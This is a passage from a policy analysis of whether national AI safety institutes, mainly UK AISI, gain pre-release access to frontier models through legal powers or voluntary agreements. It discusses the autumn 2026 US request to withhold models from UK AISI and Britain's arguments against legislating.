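Of the four institutes, only South Korea's has its own legal basis, but it also differs from the others in many ways besides its law. It is a year younger than the British institute, and the most advanced models come from companies outside South Korea. Britain was the first to reach an agreement with the leading developers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The US government has legal authority over American developers, whether or not an act mentions CAISI.

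Any of these differences could explain why one institute has more access than another. Even if Article 12 had doubled the Korean AISI's budget, the institute might still have less money than UK AISI, and the table would look much the same.

UK AISI, CAISI and J-AISI all signed agreements with developers before any act named them, and the Korean AISI opened with 24 partner organisations before South Korea's act had passed. The Korean institute signed its agreement with OpenAI five months after the act took effect, but OpenAI was also expanding its cooperation with South Korea on security at the time. There is no sign that OpenAI waited for the institute to have a basis in statute.

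Article 12 does not require developers to do anything, so South Korea's experience cannot show what compulsory access would achieve. The events of autumn 2026 in Britain are better evidence of that.

### When UK AISI lost access to new models

In September 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI reportedly would not get to test those models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

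The White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with foreign partners. An American official said the reason was that "they're American companies".

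The restriction did not last long. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to keep UK AISI's access. They had held talks at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He said the institute was now testing the latest models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

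This episode supports the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. UK AISI lost its access within a few weeks without anyone breaking a law. Diplomacy restored it, but by then some models were already on sale and could no longer be tested before release.

It is less clear that a British law would have prevented the loss. The White House made only a request, so a legal duty in Britain would have given the companies a good reason to refuse. They could also have complied with both governments by launching later in Britain. If the White House had issued an order, the companies would have faced conflicting laws and would probably have obeyed their own government. Such an order is possible, since according to Stan, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier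 in the year.

An older case is better evidence that a legal duty could help an institute get access to models. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment. The companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit months before. The obstacle seems to have been the developers themselves, and a legal duty backed by a large fine could have changed their minds.

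Voluntary access also affects what testers are willing to ask for. After the dispute over weights, British officials put good relations with the companies ahead of pressing for deeper access. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". A table of agreements omits the tests that testers did not propose for this reason.

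### Would developers share less with a regulator?

Germany's plans are based on the opposite concern, that developers will share less with an institute that is too close to regulators such as BNetzA. Suppose a developer voluntarily shows DE-AISI an unreleased model, and the testers find that its safeguards are weak. If BNetzA learned of this and alerted the Commission, the developer could face an investigation and a large fine. A developer that expected this might refuse the test, and the government would then know less about the model than if it had kept the testers and regulators apart.

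This reasoning is sound, but little evidence shows how much it matters in practice. DE-AISI is only a few months old, and no developer is known to have refused it access for this reason. Pralle and colleagues cite UK AISI as an institute that benefited from having no regulatory role. UK AISI has the best record of access outside the United States, but it was also the first institute and has far more money and staff than most. Its separation from regulators also did not protect it in September 2026.

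South Korea and Japan provide only weak evidence against the German view. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Korean AISI when the AI Basic Act already placed safety duties on developers. Anthropic signed with J-AISI a month after the AI Promotion Act was fully in force. Neither law deterred the companies, but developers had little to fear from either government because South Korea had suspended its small fines and Japan's act has no penalties.

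The German argument is only against passing testers' findings to an enforcer, and a law could require access without allowing that. Britain does something similar for air crashes. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require witnesses to give evidence, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts the release of its records.

A similar AI law could require a developer to give UK AISI access to its model and forbid regulators from using the results to fine the developer. But a regulator might then have to ignore proof of a serious breach. A developer could also do only what the law required, for example by answering testers' questions slowly and volunteering nothing. Compulsion is therefore a better way to get access to a model than to get its engineers to speak frankly.

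### Why does Britain say it will not legislate?

The British government once promised to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. It did so in its response to the Commons science committee's report on AI governance, where it also agreed that AI needed its own legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government presented the statutory footing as a way to strengthen the institute's *voluntary* collaboration with developers.

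By December 2026 the UK government was arguing the opposite. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, Press Association, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He was rejecting calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

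Reynolds's main argument was that it "would be counterproductive" for Britain to take a legal step that lost it access to frontier models (Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also argued that no single country could solve the problem by law, because developers in the United States build the most advanced models first and those in China follow.

The South Korean news site AI Post reported two further reasons in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英* (2026) ("Britain rules out its own AI law despite a flood of warnings"). Reynolds thought a law could be out of date by the time Parliament passed it. British officials also feared that EU-style rules could lead the United States to restrict UK AISI's access to models before release.

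These arguments involve two kinds of access. Reynolds seems to have meant whether people and businesses in Britain could use the best models, while the officials were worried about the institute's access for testing. A law could affect one without the other. A developer might sell a model in Britain without giving UK AISI early access, or let the institute test it but delay the British launch.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases to customers in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith, who opposes new British powers, blames regulation for the delays.

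The figures give Reynolds limited support. Britain had no general AI law, yet developers held back 7% of releases there, so those cases must have other causes, such as privacy law or a company's own launch plans. The EU's rate is four percentage points higher, so even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, it would have affected about one release in 25. A narrow British duty to allow testing might affect fewer, although losing a single model could matter a great deal if it was the best at finding security flaws.

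The officials' fear for the institute's access is reasonable but hard to test. The White House showed in September that it was willing to interfere with UK AISI's work even though Britain had no law on frontier AI, so avoiding regulation did not protect that access. Washington's wish to review American models first seems to have mattered more. British ministers persuaded it to change course within weeks, which a new British law might have made harder.

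A narrow, flexible bill of the kind the Tony Blair Institute recommends could keep the law from becoming outdated by leaving technical details, such as thresholds and the terms of model access, for later decisions. South Korea has done this by putting its compute threshold in a decree. The drawback is that ministers, not Parliament, would decide much of what the law required.

Reynolds is right that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The business committee agrees, but concludes that Britain needs both domestic law and international cooperation. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could remove the conflict of September 2026 if it required governments to let each other's institutes test new models, but the United States would have to agree to it.

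The UK government has proposed some compulsion. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The stated aim was to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Details are to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

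Smith reads the new clause much more broadly. She argues that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise them for refusing. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

Even on a narrower reading, the clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position seven weeks later. If powers over foreign developers would make Britain lose access to their models, the powers in the cyber bill could do the same. Ministers might reply that the bill covers only AI that essential services depend on, whereas compulsory testing would apply to every frontier model. But energy companies and hospitals are likely to use the same leading models as everyone else, so both measures could affect nearly the same developers.
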